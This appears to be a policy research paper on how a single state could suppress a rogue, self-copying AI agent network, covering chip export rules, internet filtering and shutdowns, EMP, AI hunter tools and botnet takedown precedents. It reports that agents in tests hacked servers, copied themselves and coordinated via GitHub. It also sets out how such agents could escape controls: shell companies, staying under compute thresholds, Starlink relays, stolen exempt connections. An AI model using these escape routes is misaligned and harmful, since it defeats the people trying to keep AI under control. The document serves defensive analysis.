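The checks may be more useful after an attack than before it. If the authorities find one rogue copy, they can use the cloud firm's records to find other accounts with the same card, name or address, and close them all at once. Replacing a closed account also takes the network time and perhaps a bribe, so it makes new copies more slowly.

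### The remote-access rule

The most ambitious American attempt to control compute in other countries, a rule aimed at Chinese companies, took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to firms headquartered in China, even when the buyer is outside the country, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May (Quartz, 2026). Chinese firms could still rent such chips in data centres owned by others, for example in Malaysia. According to BIS (2026), the new rule closes that route.

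Under the rule, anyone exporting or passing on chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies worldwide, and also when a data centre later changes its customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving such companies must also identify their end users. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

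Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common 80-gigabyte chip, has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. At 170 agents per server, as estimated earlier, about 16,000 agents could run below the threshold. Linked data centres that share work count as one, but a network with servers spread among unconnected hosts would stay well under the limit at each.

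Rogue agents also escape the rule because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and a self-sovereign agent has none. An agent renting computing power through a shell company in the Netherlands would count as an ordinary Dutch customer.

The rule also does not shut down servers that are already running. Data centres that already provide significant compute to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", in the words quoted by Morrison Foerster. A data centre that ignored the deadline could lose its next delivery of chips.

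Even so, the threat could be useful against agent networks. The operator of a Malaysian data centre that depends on American-designed chips has reason to do what Washington asks. The United States could make quick removal of rogue agents a condition of further supply, which would shorten the lifetime of copies abroad. In the last section's model, halving that lifetime cut the share that one state had to reach directly by well over half. The United States would still be acting alone in the sense that no other government had to agree, though foreign firms would do much of the work.

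### Locating chips

Export rules depend on chips staying where the seller said they would go. Location verification checks this remotely. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the trip there and back takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. If someone has moved the chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply to a server in Singapore takes at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot shorten this delay, though a slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is.

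Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location-verification software for its chips, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for exported advanced chips. Tang reports that a proposal now in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export-control law to cover remote access.

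A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet or block its replies. The authorities would then know that the chip was missing but not where it had gone. Someone who extracted the secret key could have another machine answer from where the chip was supposed to be. The scheme would not cover older chips without the feature, chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei, or household devices.

Moreover, the check establishes only where a chip is, not what runs on it. A properly licensed server in Singapore would pass every test even if it were running a rogue agent. The main benefit for a state hunting agents would be a list of places with enough compute to host them.

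Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in such a list. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips each had 80 gigabytes of memory, they would fill 17,500 eight-chip servers, enough to run about three million agents under the earlier assumptions. Some smugglers are suspected of using intermediaries that appear lawful. According to Tang, Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

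The companies that bought smuggled chips presumably use most of them themselves, and would have their own reasons to remove a rogue agent. The Chinese government could order them to do so, but the US government could not.

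## Control through the internet: filtering, national shutdowns and a global shutdown

A state that cannot reach the machines running an agent network may still be able to interrupt the traffic between them. It can filter particular traffic, cut its own country off from the internet, or try to bring down the internet worldwide. A copy of an agent with its weights on a local machine would keep running in all three cases, but it would lose contact with other copies and most ways to earn money or install itself elsewhere.

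The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each under one organisation's control. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. Neighbouring networks pass these announcements on, so a router in Brazil can find a route to a server in Japan. People and programs usually identify a server by name, such as example.org, and the domain name system (DNS) supplies the matching numerical address. Networks exchange traffic over private links or at internet exchange points, which are buildings where many networks connect. Submarine cables carry almost all the traffic between continents.

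### Filtering

Filters work on several of these steps at once. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that anyone in Iran who looks up a banned site gets a false address. If they already have the right address, the filter finds the site's name in the opening message of the encrypted connection and injects a command that ends the connection. People get around this with Tor or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the final destination by sending everything through an encrypted tunnel to a server abroad.

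China has spent more than a decade trying to block tools that get around its internet filtering, such as Tor. *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* (Ensafi et al., 2015) studied one method. When traffic crossing the border resembled Tor's, other computers tried to connect to the foreign server as a Tor user's computer would. If the server answered as a Tor server would, the filter blocked its address. The study recorded these probes from more than 16,000 addresses.

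Many circumvention tools produce traffic that looks like random data from the first byte, and since November 2021 China has also blocked many connections that look like this. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu et al., 2023) describes the rules. The filter allows a connection if it starts like ordinary web traffic, contains enough readable text, or has a clear surplus of ones or zeros, and blocks the rest. Applied everywhere, these rules would wrongly block about 0.6 percent of normal traffic. China reduced these errors by applying the rules to only about a quarter of connections to certain foreign data centres.

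These methods depend on the forbidden traffic looking unusual. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages by editing a wiki and writing to code repositories, which looks like ordinary encrypted web browsing to a filter. To stop that, a state would have to block the whole site for everyone.

Russia ran into this problem in April 2018, when it ordered internet providers to block the messaging app Telegram. Telegram moved to Amazon and Google addresses, and the regulator blocked those too, at one point well over 15 million. This disrupted unrelated services, but Telegram mostly stayed online. Russia lifted the ban in June 2020. By then a new law required providers to install filtering equipment that the regulator controls directly.

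The restrictions of 2025 and 2026 have had more effect, though the figures conflict. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports that Telegram's daily reach in Russia fell by 50 percent between January and May 2026. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) cites the analytics company Digital Budget, which counts people who use the Android app at least once a month. By that measure, Telegram grew from 91 million users in September 2025 to 114 million a year later, while WhatsApp fell from 82 million to 57.9 million. Both Telegram figures could be right if most people can still connect but no longer do so every day.

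People can also switch to another service. Oleg Matveychev, deputy chair of the information committee in Russia's lower house, said that Telegram's traffic kept falling even though many people used VPNs, because VPNs are inconvenient. He claimed that 140 million people had registered with Max, the state-backed alternative (Говорит Москва's *В Госдуме констатировали «неуклонное падение» рейтингов Telegram* (2026)).

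Inconvenience would deter an AI agent much less than a person, because an agent can retry a failed connection thousands of times. There is some evidence of this from Iran. In the week before its January 2026 shutdown, web traffic that the internet company Cloudflare classed as probably human fell to about 35 percent of its earlier peak, and the share coming from bots rose. Aceto and colleagues think that unreliable connections were driving people away without much affecting automated traffic. If so, the same restrictions would disrupt an agent network less than the fall in Telegram's daily use suggests.

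Filtering is most useful against design A when the company serving the model is abroad and ignores the state's orders. Agents inside the country have to contact the company's servers, whose addresses the state can list and block. Blocking them could come close to domestic suppression, except for agents that use a VPN or a relay. In design B, the servers' addresses are mixed in with those of the cloud firms' other customers, so the state would have to choose, as Russia did in 2018, between blocking those customers too and leaving the agents connected. In design C, the addresses belong to homes and offices and keep changing. Tor's Snowflake system already uses volunteers' web browsers as short-lived relays, and agents on hijacked computers could relay messages for one another in a similar way. Against designs B and C, filtering would at best slow the network.

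### National shutdowns

A national shutdown stops almost all traffic across the border, whatever it contains. Iran has imposed five major disruptions of this kind since 2019. The table combines the history in Aceto and colleagues' paper with measurements by the Internet Society and Cloudflare (2026).

| Start | Length | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Limited access, mainly to domestic sites |
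| September 2022 | About 100 hours, in nightly cuts over two weeks | Fixed lines |
| June 2025 | About 12 days | About 10 percent of international traffic |
| 8 January 2026 | 10 to 19 days, depending on what counts as the end | Almost nothing, at first not even domestic sites |
| 28 February 2026 | 87 or 88 days | Well under 1 percent of international traffic, and domestic sites |

Iran has changed how it shuts down the internet. In 2019 it withdrew some of its BGP announcements, so routers in other countries no longer had routes to many Iranian addresses. In 2026 most of the announcements stayed in place, and equipment at the border discarded the data instead. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) counted about 935,000 Iranian machines visible from abroad before the January shutdown, about 19,000 by 24 January, and about 10,000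 at the lowest point of the second shutdown.

#### Why Iran can do this

Nearly all of Iran's international internet traffic passes through one state-owned firm, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. A smaller gateway mainly serves universities. Iran's competing operators all depend on the state firm for international connections, so the government can cut them all off from the rest of the world with one order. Iran has also built a domestic network that keeps banks and government services running when international connections are cut. During the second 2026 shutdown, copies of an agent on different Iranian machines could have kept exchanging messages over this network.

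The United States has no such gateway. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) suggests that the US government might be able to isolate the country by making every American backbone provider withdraw its BGP announcements at once, though he considers even that a serious challenge. The providers are private firms that could contest such an order, and the government's powers to compel them are largely untested. Much of the world also relies on American cloud services and AI models, so disconnecting the country would cut off foreign hospitals and banks as well as foreign agents.

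Cutting a country off from the global internet is rare even in wartime. NetBlocks, a monitoring group quoted by SBS, knows of no other conflict in which an entire country has gone offline in this way.

#### What got through

The machines that stayed reachable behind Iran's gateway were mainly in mobile operators' core systems, the state's backbone network and the gateway company itself. An agent that had already broken into one of them might have kept its connection. Officials also had special SIM cards that gave them access to the global internet, and during the shutdown the government extended this access to some professions (Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026)). An agent would have reason to steal any of these exempt connections.

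Between the two shutdowns, from late January to the end of February, Iran tried a compromise called an allowlist, which blocks everything except approved services. An allowlist defeats almost every circumvention tool that relies on an ordinary connection, because the tool's server is not on the list. But the approved services included ChatGPT and GitHub. Agents calling OpenAI's models might have kept access to them, and agents in British tests had used GitHub as a message board. Any allowlist broad enough to keep an economy working will probably include some site where agents can leave messages for one another.

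Satellite links bypass the gateway. Civil rights groups have helped to smuggle about 50,000 terminals for the satellite service Starlink into Iran since the protests of 2022. In January the government jammed the signals, and some areas lost up to 80 percent of the data, while others were barely affected. Fifty thousand terminals is only one for every 1,800 of Iran's 90 million people, but a single terminal could relay short messages for many agents on the domestic network.

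Mohammad Hafez Hakami, an Iranian deputy communications minister, reportedly said in September that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut off the internet in a crisis and would have to cut off electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) interprets this as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals, since a power cut would also stop hospitals and the state's own operations.

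Bitcoin payments seem to have gotten through more easily than most other data during Iran's second shutdown. According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026), Bitcoin activity fell to about a fifth of its normal level when the shutdown began, then climbed above three-quarters while internet traffic stayed below 1 percent. A Bitcoin payment takes only a few hundred bytes of data. The figures don't identify who made the payments, and they may largely reflect people with privileged access. Still, they suggest that an agent with occasional access could spend its savings, though it would have trouble doing the online work that earned them.

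#### What it cost

Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put the direct cost of the shutdown at $30–40 million a day and thought indirect losses were probably twice as large. The total for 88 days would then be about $8–11 billion. NetBlocks estimated direct losses alone at $3.287 billion, Independent Persian reported. The communications minister said about 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet.

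The damage also outlasted the shutdown. Filter.Watch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) reports that two days after the border reopened, traffic was still about 60 percent of its level before January, and that the authorities were deliberately slowing it.

The government said it had closed the border for military reasons. Yet the communications minister said that about 500 communications sites had come under attack during the war. Filter.Watch treats this as proof that cyberattacks continued despite the shutdown. The minister may have meant physical attacks on masts and buildings, so the statement is weak evidence either way. A shutdown would certainly stop most agents abroad from reaching machines inside the country, which domestic suppression would not do.

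#### What it would do to an agent network

In design A, a national shutdown would immediately stop agents inside the country if the model ran abroad and the agents had no exempt line or satellite link. If the model ran inside the country, the shutdown would also stop agents abroad that depended on it, though an order to the company would do far less harm.

In design B, copies on servers inside the country would keep running until the rent came due. At the earlier estimate of $384 a day, keeping an eight-chip server through an 88-day shutdown would take about $33,800 in savings, or a provider willing to wait for payment. In design C, copies run on hijacked computers, so they pay no rent and could wait for the connection to return. In both designs, copies could also keep spreading over the domestic network unless the state shut that down too.

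Importing new copies would become very expensive. At times during the shutdown, people in Tehran paid about $7.50 per gigabyte, compared with $2.25 for 30 gigabytes normally, a hundredfold increase. At that price, downloading the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 would cost about $2,800 instead of $28. But somebody in the country may already have the weights on a drive.

A shutdown in one country would hardly affect the network elsewhere. In the model of one state and the rest of the world, blocking new copies at the border has the same effect as removing them the moment they arrive. If the country would otherwise receive half of all new copies, this lowers the worldwide reproduction number only from 1.35 to 1.25. A country that would receive 1 percent of them can lower the number by only about 1 percent, or less if the agents copy themselves to other countries instead.

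### Shutting down the internet worldwide

Vermeer's paper covers almost exactly the problem of global suppression by one state. He imagines a rogue AI that is spreading around the world and threatens catastrophe. He considers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, which excludes local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. For the internet, he examines attacks on routing, domain names and physical connections.

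#### Routing

The companies at the core of the internet, known as Tier 1 providers, can reach every other network without paying anyone to carry their traffic. If they all withdrew their BGP announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To shut down the internet this way, the American government would need control over almost all of them at the same time. No official list of these companies exists, and Vermeer thinks most are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically.

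He considers a shortcut through BGPsec, a security extension that makes routers check digital certificates before they accept a route. The certificates depend on five regional registries. Anyone who controlled the registries could revoke the Tier 1 providers' certificates, and every network using BGPsec would reject those providers' routes. But only one of the five registries is in the United States, and few networks use BGPsec. In a small 2022 survey of organisations interested in routing security, only 15 percent had reviewed or tested an early version.

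Even a successful attack on routing might not stop a capable AI, which could set up new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

#### Names

Vermeer finds DNS the more promising target. Every lookup ultimately depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations operate. Nine are based in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Each "server" is a name shared by many machines, nearly 2,000 across all 13, so an operator would have to push any change out to its machines around the world.

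Domain names would still work at first, because other DNS servers keep caches of recent answers and use them until they expire. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Many network administrators also keep a copy of the root servers' file, which they could use in the meantime.

The main weakness is that DNS exists largely for human convenience, and an agent that has saved other agents' numerical addresses does not need to look up their names. In design A, agents could lose access to the model once its provider's name stopped working, but only if they had not stored the provider's address. In designs B and C, a network could prepare for an attack on DNS by giving every copy a list of addresses a few kilobytes in size. Most people and businesses have no such list, so they would probably suffer more than the agents.

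#### Cables and exchange points

The most thorough approach would be to disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,500 active internet exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned, but a few exchanges, in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. One 2016 estimate was that 50–70 percent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in a single Virginia county. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of traffic. Of the five locations he names, only Ashburn is in the United States. To disconnect the other four without the host countries' help, Washington would have to sabotage sites abroad, mostly in allied countries.

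He nevertheless judges complete disconnection physically impossible on any useful timescale. Thousands of people would have to unplug equipment at hundreds of sites. Large companies have private links, and even private submarine cables, that bypass the public exchanges. Satellites would still work, and so would the connections within each country if the cables between continents were lost. Traffic would slow down and take other routes.

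Slower traffic would hinder an agent network's spread more than its coordination. Over a connection of 1 megabit per second, the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 would take about 35 days to transfer, while a message of a thousand characters would take about a hundredth of a second. Copies could therefore keep planning together even where they could no longer send their weights to new machines. A much smaller model could still be sent to a home computer with a slow connection.

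A shutdown would also hinder the authorities, who would have to track down copies without the internet. Suppose it made both copying and removal five times slower everywhere. Each copy would make new copies at a fifth of the rate but last five times as long, so the reproduction number would not change. With half of new copies landing in the acting state, it would stay at 1.35, and the network would double every 225 days instead of every 45. The state would gain time but would not achieve global suppression. To make the network shrink, it would have to slow copying more than it slowed its own search, and Vermeer says the state would still need some other method to remove the copies.

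### Nuclear electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics below. Vermeer considers this option because, unlike an internet shutdown, it could destroy the machines themselves, and because the United States could carry it out alone.

At its peak, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could ruin the components attached to it. The pulse would exceed three-quarters of this strength only in an area of about 100,000 square kilometres directly beneath each explosion. Covering the contiguous United States at that level would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere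 needs time to recover between pulses.

Buildings also protect the electronics inside them. Metal siding without windows weakens the field about tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up only 50 volts, and concrete helps too. Large data centres, the likeliest targets, may be better protected than ordinary homes. A pulse might therefore do less damage to servers running design B than to the household devices of design C, and it could spare an unplugged, stored drive full of weights. It would not reliably eradicate either design.

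The wider power grid would be more vulnerable than the data centres, and its failure might stop many agents indirectly. A grid failure would also deprive people of the electricity and communications they needed to fight the remaining copies. The pulse would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to the data centres would probably be better where officials know which ones to target.

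### AI tools that hunt a rogue AI

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are still speculative. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing capacity the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into the machines running the rogue AI and delete it.

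If a rogue agent's reproduction number were 2.5 with every suitable machine free, the vermin would have to occupy more than 60 percent of those machines to bring the number below 1, assuming that the agent could not evict them. The owners of the occupied machines would also lose the use of them. Vermeer suggests building in a kill switch so that people could remove the vermin afterwards, but notes that the rogue AI might discover and use it.

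A hunter would do less collateral damage and would be most useful against design C. It could remove copies abroad without waiting for a foreign government or the machine's owner to act, which would raise the removal rate where one state's orders have no effect. It would also have more computing power, since it could run openly in large data centres while the rogue AI could use only the machines it managed to rent or hijack.

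Both tools would need strong hacking skills. This looks easier to achieve than it did when Vermeer wrote in November 2025, because agents have since broken into deliberately weak servers and installed working copies of themselves. Controlling a hunter is the harder problem, because it might be too slow to catch its target if it had to ask permission before each step, but could become a second rogue AI if it were free to act as it saw fit. It would also need a working internet to reach the copies, so a government would have to send it out before attempting a shutdown.

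## What police operations against botnets have achieved

A botnet is a set of computers infected with malicious software and controlled remotely without their owners' consent. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal bank passwords, hide the source of their traffic, or flood a target with so much traffic that it stops working (a denial-of-service attack). Police and security firms have been trying to shut botnets down for nearly two decades, which makes botnets the closest precedent for a hostile agent network, especially one of design C, which also runs on strangers' machines in many countries.

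### How botnets work and how police attack them

In the simpler botnet design, every infected machine, or bot, gets instructions from a central command server. If the police take down that server, the bots stop receiving instructions. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass commands directly to one another. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that disrupting parts of such a botnet "does not necessarily bring down the wider network".

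Police often begin by seizing command servers, or the domain names through which bots find them. They can also redirect the bots to a harmless server, a technique called sinkholing. A redirected machine is still infected, but it no longer receives the criminals' orders. The harmless server records the machine's address, so internet providers can warn the owner.

With a court's permission, police can also send the bots a command that removes the malware. Since December 2016, a single American judge has been able to approve this for machines in five or more federal court districts. Finally, police can arrest operators who are in a country that will cooperate.

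### Four older cases

The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected several million Windows computers. From February 2009, a coalition of security firms, researchers and domain registries blocked or took over the domain names its author could have used to send commands. This required help from about 110 registries, most of them national. The author still got new versions of the worm onto some infected machines in March and April, but later abandoned the botnet. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found almost a million computers still infected six years later. National clean-up centres had made no visible difference, and the number of infected computers was falling more slowly than the number running Windows XP.

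Criminals used GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet, to steal more than $100 million, mostly from bank accounts. The FBI estimated that it had 500,000 to a million machines, about a quarter of them in the United States. In June 2014, police from more than ten countries joined security firms in redirecting the bots to a substitute server. Six weeks later, the Justice Department reported that the operators had lost control of nearly all the active bots, but that the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31 percent. A successor appeared that July and reached only around ten thousand machines. The operation succeeded even though the botnet's accused leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, stayed free in Russia.

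Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. It had infected more than 1.6 million computers in under ten months when police from eight countries seized its servers in January 2021. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that there were several hundred servers and that Britain's National Crime Agency had spent nearly two years helping to map the network. The police redirected the bots, and Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, reports that national computer-emergency teams received information on victims so they could arrange the clean-up. In April, a file from the German police removed the malware from machines that were still connected. Emotet returned in November, when another botnet, Trickbot, began installing it. By March 2022 the telecoms company Lumen had counted about 130,000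 new bots, roughly 8 percent of the earlier 1.6 million.

The Qakbot botnet included more than 700,000 machines in August 2023, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected them to its own servers, which sent machines in the United States and elsewhere a command to download an uninstaller. Six European countries took part. Nobody announced any arrests, and Microsoft saw a new version of Qakbot in a small email campaign that December. Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* reports that police from seven countries acted against Qakbot again in May 2025, along with six other kinds of malware.

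Police operations against GameOver Zeus, Emotet and Qakbot took control away from the operators within days, and the new versions and successors that followed started out much smaller. None of these operations eradicated its botnet, and neither did the coalition against Conficker.

### Botnets of household devices

The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 consist mainly of TV boxes, cameras and home routers. In March 2026, American authorities seized domains and virtual servers belonging to four such botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canada and Germany acted against their suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts their combined size at more than three million devices, with hundreds of thousands in the United States. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per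 second, a record.

The best available measure of what happened next is Cloudflare's count of attacks above 1 terabit per second on its own network. The first three figures come from SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* and the last from Cloudflare.

| Quarter | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 219 |
| January to March 2026 | 130 |
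| April to June 2026 | 805 |
| July to September 2026 | 251 |

After the takedown of the four botnets on 19 March, the number of attacks rose sixfold in the second quarter, then fell in the third. Cloudflare says the fall coincided with the takedown, but if the operation did reduce attacks, the effect took more than three months to show. There were still more attacks in the third quarter than in the last quarter of 2025.

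One possible reason is that other criminals wanted the same devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on the day of the operation that several newer botnets had copied the way Kimwolf spread and were competing with it. Kimwolf also survived. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that a new version had been running since February, before the seizure, and that the botnet was still a threat in August despite an arrest in May.

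Earlier operations against Kimwolf's servers had not stopped it either. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* says that Lumen and its partners had disrupted more than 550 command servers linked to Kimwolf and Aisuru since October 2025, yet Kimwolf had grown to over two million devices. Fixing the weakness that Kimwolf used to spread seems to have been more effective. The security start-up Synthient published the weakness in January 2026, and dozens of companies fixed it without any government having to reach the infected devices. According to Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, this helped to break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces.

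Those companies were residential proxy services, which rent out household internet connections so that customers can hide where their traffic comes from. Some of these services are themselves botnets. In July 2026, Google and the FBI acted against one called NetNut, which had at least two million devices. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control the devices and switched off apps containing its software on certified Android devices. The FBI seized hundreds of domains.

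Google (2026) believes that NetNut lost millions of devices as a result. But it also reports that after it disrupted a competitor, IPIDEA, in January, proxy operators who lost their own devices bought capacity from rivals and carried on as resellers. An agent network of design B that lost its servers at one cloud firm could similarly rent servers from another, if it still had money and the new firm accepted it as a customer.

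In late October 2026, Google and other companies, working with Japan's National Police Agency, dismantled the XCPE botnet. It had more than 1.3 million TV boxes in over 200 countries and territories, according to Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026). The company that made the boxes had installed the malware. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Videostrong Technology, a Chinese company, and says that it sold criminals access to its customers' devices. Google took legal action against the botnet's command servers and domains, and barred Videostrong from selling devices with Google's apps preinstalled. Google forecasts that the operation will also cut criminals off from at least ten million other devices.

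### A peer-to-peer botnet after 23 years

The best precedent for disrupting a network without a central controller is the operation against Sality, a botnet that had been running since 2003. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike redirected Sality's bots to servers it controlled. American authorities seized domains linked to the botnet, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains in Europe, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

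Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that the police work dated back to 2017. CrowdStrike calls the botnet irrecoverable. That may prove right, but the company was judging its own operation the day after it took place.

How large the success was depends on which number is used. Kapko says that Sality infected more than 11 million devices. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) says that 11 million internet addresses were linked to the botnet over its lifetime, and that it had at most one million machines at once. A home computer's address can change many times in 23 years, so a count of addresses can exceed the number of devices. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* says that by the time of the operation, the operator could send malware to just over 15,000 machines.

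Sality had therefore lost about 98 percent of its machines before the takedown, most likely because people replaced their old Windows computers. The Brain virus declined in a similar way when PCs stopped starting from floppy disks. Sality could renew its infections without any effort from the operator, but it could not keep up with changes in the machines it infected. Some computers remain infected, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation, is working with internet providers to find them.

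### What one state did alone

The United States has removed malware from computers within its borders several times. In January 2025, it announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, malware that Chinese state hackers use, from about 4,258 American computers. French police and the security firm Sekoia had developed the method. Sekoia had earlier taken over an abandoned command server that infected computers at 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses were still contacting every day, so the FBI cleaned roughly one computer for every twenty of those addresses. France and other countries ran their own clean-ups.

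American operations against Russian military hackers have been similarly limited. In early 2024, a court allowed the FBI to disable a network of hundreds of routers that a Russian military intelligence unit had built with criminal malware called Moobot. The unit later built another router network. The U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* describes an operation to neutralise only "the U.S. portion" of it. Others also kept using Moobot. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) reports a server with the botnet's source code and records of active attacks.

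Germany had a comparable experience with BadBox, malware that came preinstalled on cheap Android devices. In December 2024, Germany redirected the traffic of more than 30,000 infected devices in the country. SecurityWeek's *BadBox Botnet Powered by 1 Million Android Devices Disrupted* reports that a second version had affected over a million devices worldwide by the time companies partially disrupted it. By July 2025 the count was over ten million, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). The two worldwide figures come from different companies, so the botnet may not have grown tenfold in a few months. Still, Germany was able to protect many of its own households without having much effect on the worldwide total.

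A state can also keep infections low over a longer period. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) compared internet providers in 60 countries. Dutch providers, which share data on infected customers through an organisation called AbuseHUB, consistently ranked among the ten or so cleanest. They also did better than most providers in other countries with mature anti-botnet programmes. However, the ranking does not show that AbuseHUB was the cause, and the Conficker study found no visible effect from national clean-up centres.

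A single state can disrupt a botnet worldwide if the botnet depends on something in that state's territory. For example, the registry for all .com domain names is an American company, so an American court order can disconnect bots in every country if they rely on a .com name. In September 2026, the United States seized domain names used by QScan and QTRouter, two systems that a private Chinese company used for espionage. Uren (2026) notes that both systems depended on domain names written into their software, but expects China to keep building botnets because they are so useful. Two months later, American authorities removed the malware Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized American domain names used to spread it, according to *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026). The authorities blame Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American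 victims.

When the servers or suspects were abroad, the police usually needed foreign partners, and sometimes only one state could act. The banking botnet Dyre was run from Moscow, where police arrested suspected members of the group in November 2015. *Marked for Disruption* notes that the operation coincided with a sudden worldwide fall in malicious downloads. The United States could clean infected computers at home but had no power to make arrests in Moscow.

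### Time to act and time to rebuild

Criminals often rebuild a botnet in less time than police spent preparing to take it down. Emotet was back ten months after an operation that had taken nearly two years to prepare, and Qakbot was back in under four months. *Marked for Disruption* cites research by Edwards and colleagues, who found that most takedowns had little effect on spam after six weeks, although operations that included seizures worked best in the long run.

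Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks recover faster still. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined a series of police operations against them that began in December 2022. Over half the sites that police seized in the first wave returned under new names, typically within a day. The new sites attracted far fewer visitors, but the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. These businesses had to replace only a website and could keep using the machines behind it.

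European and North American police have responded by repeating their operations. Since 2024 they have run Operation Endgame, a campaign against botnets and the malware that criminals use to break into computers. The table draws on Fortune (2024), Riehle, heise online's *Operation Endgame 3* and Witts's *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* (2026).

| Phase | Servers taken down | Other results |
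|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 domains, 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 domains, 20 arrest warrants, €3.5 million seized |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | Action against the Elysium botnet |
| June 2026 | Over 300 | 27 million stolen credentials recovered, over €41 million frozen |

The number of servers is a poor measure of how much crime the police prevented. Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* reports that the May 2025 phase of Operation Endgame targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first phase. Eight countries took part in the latest phase, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

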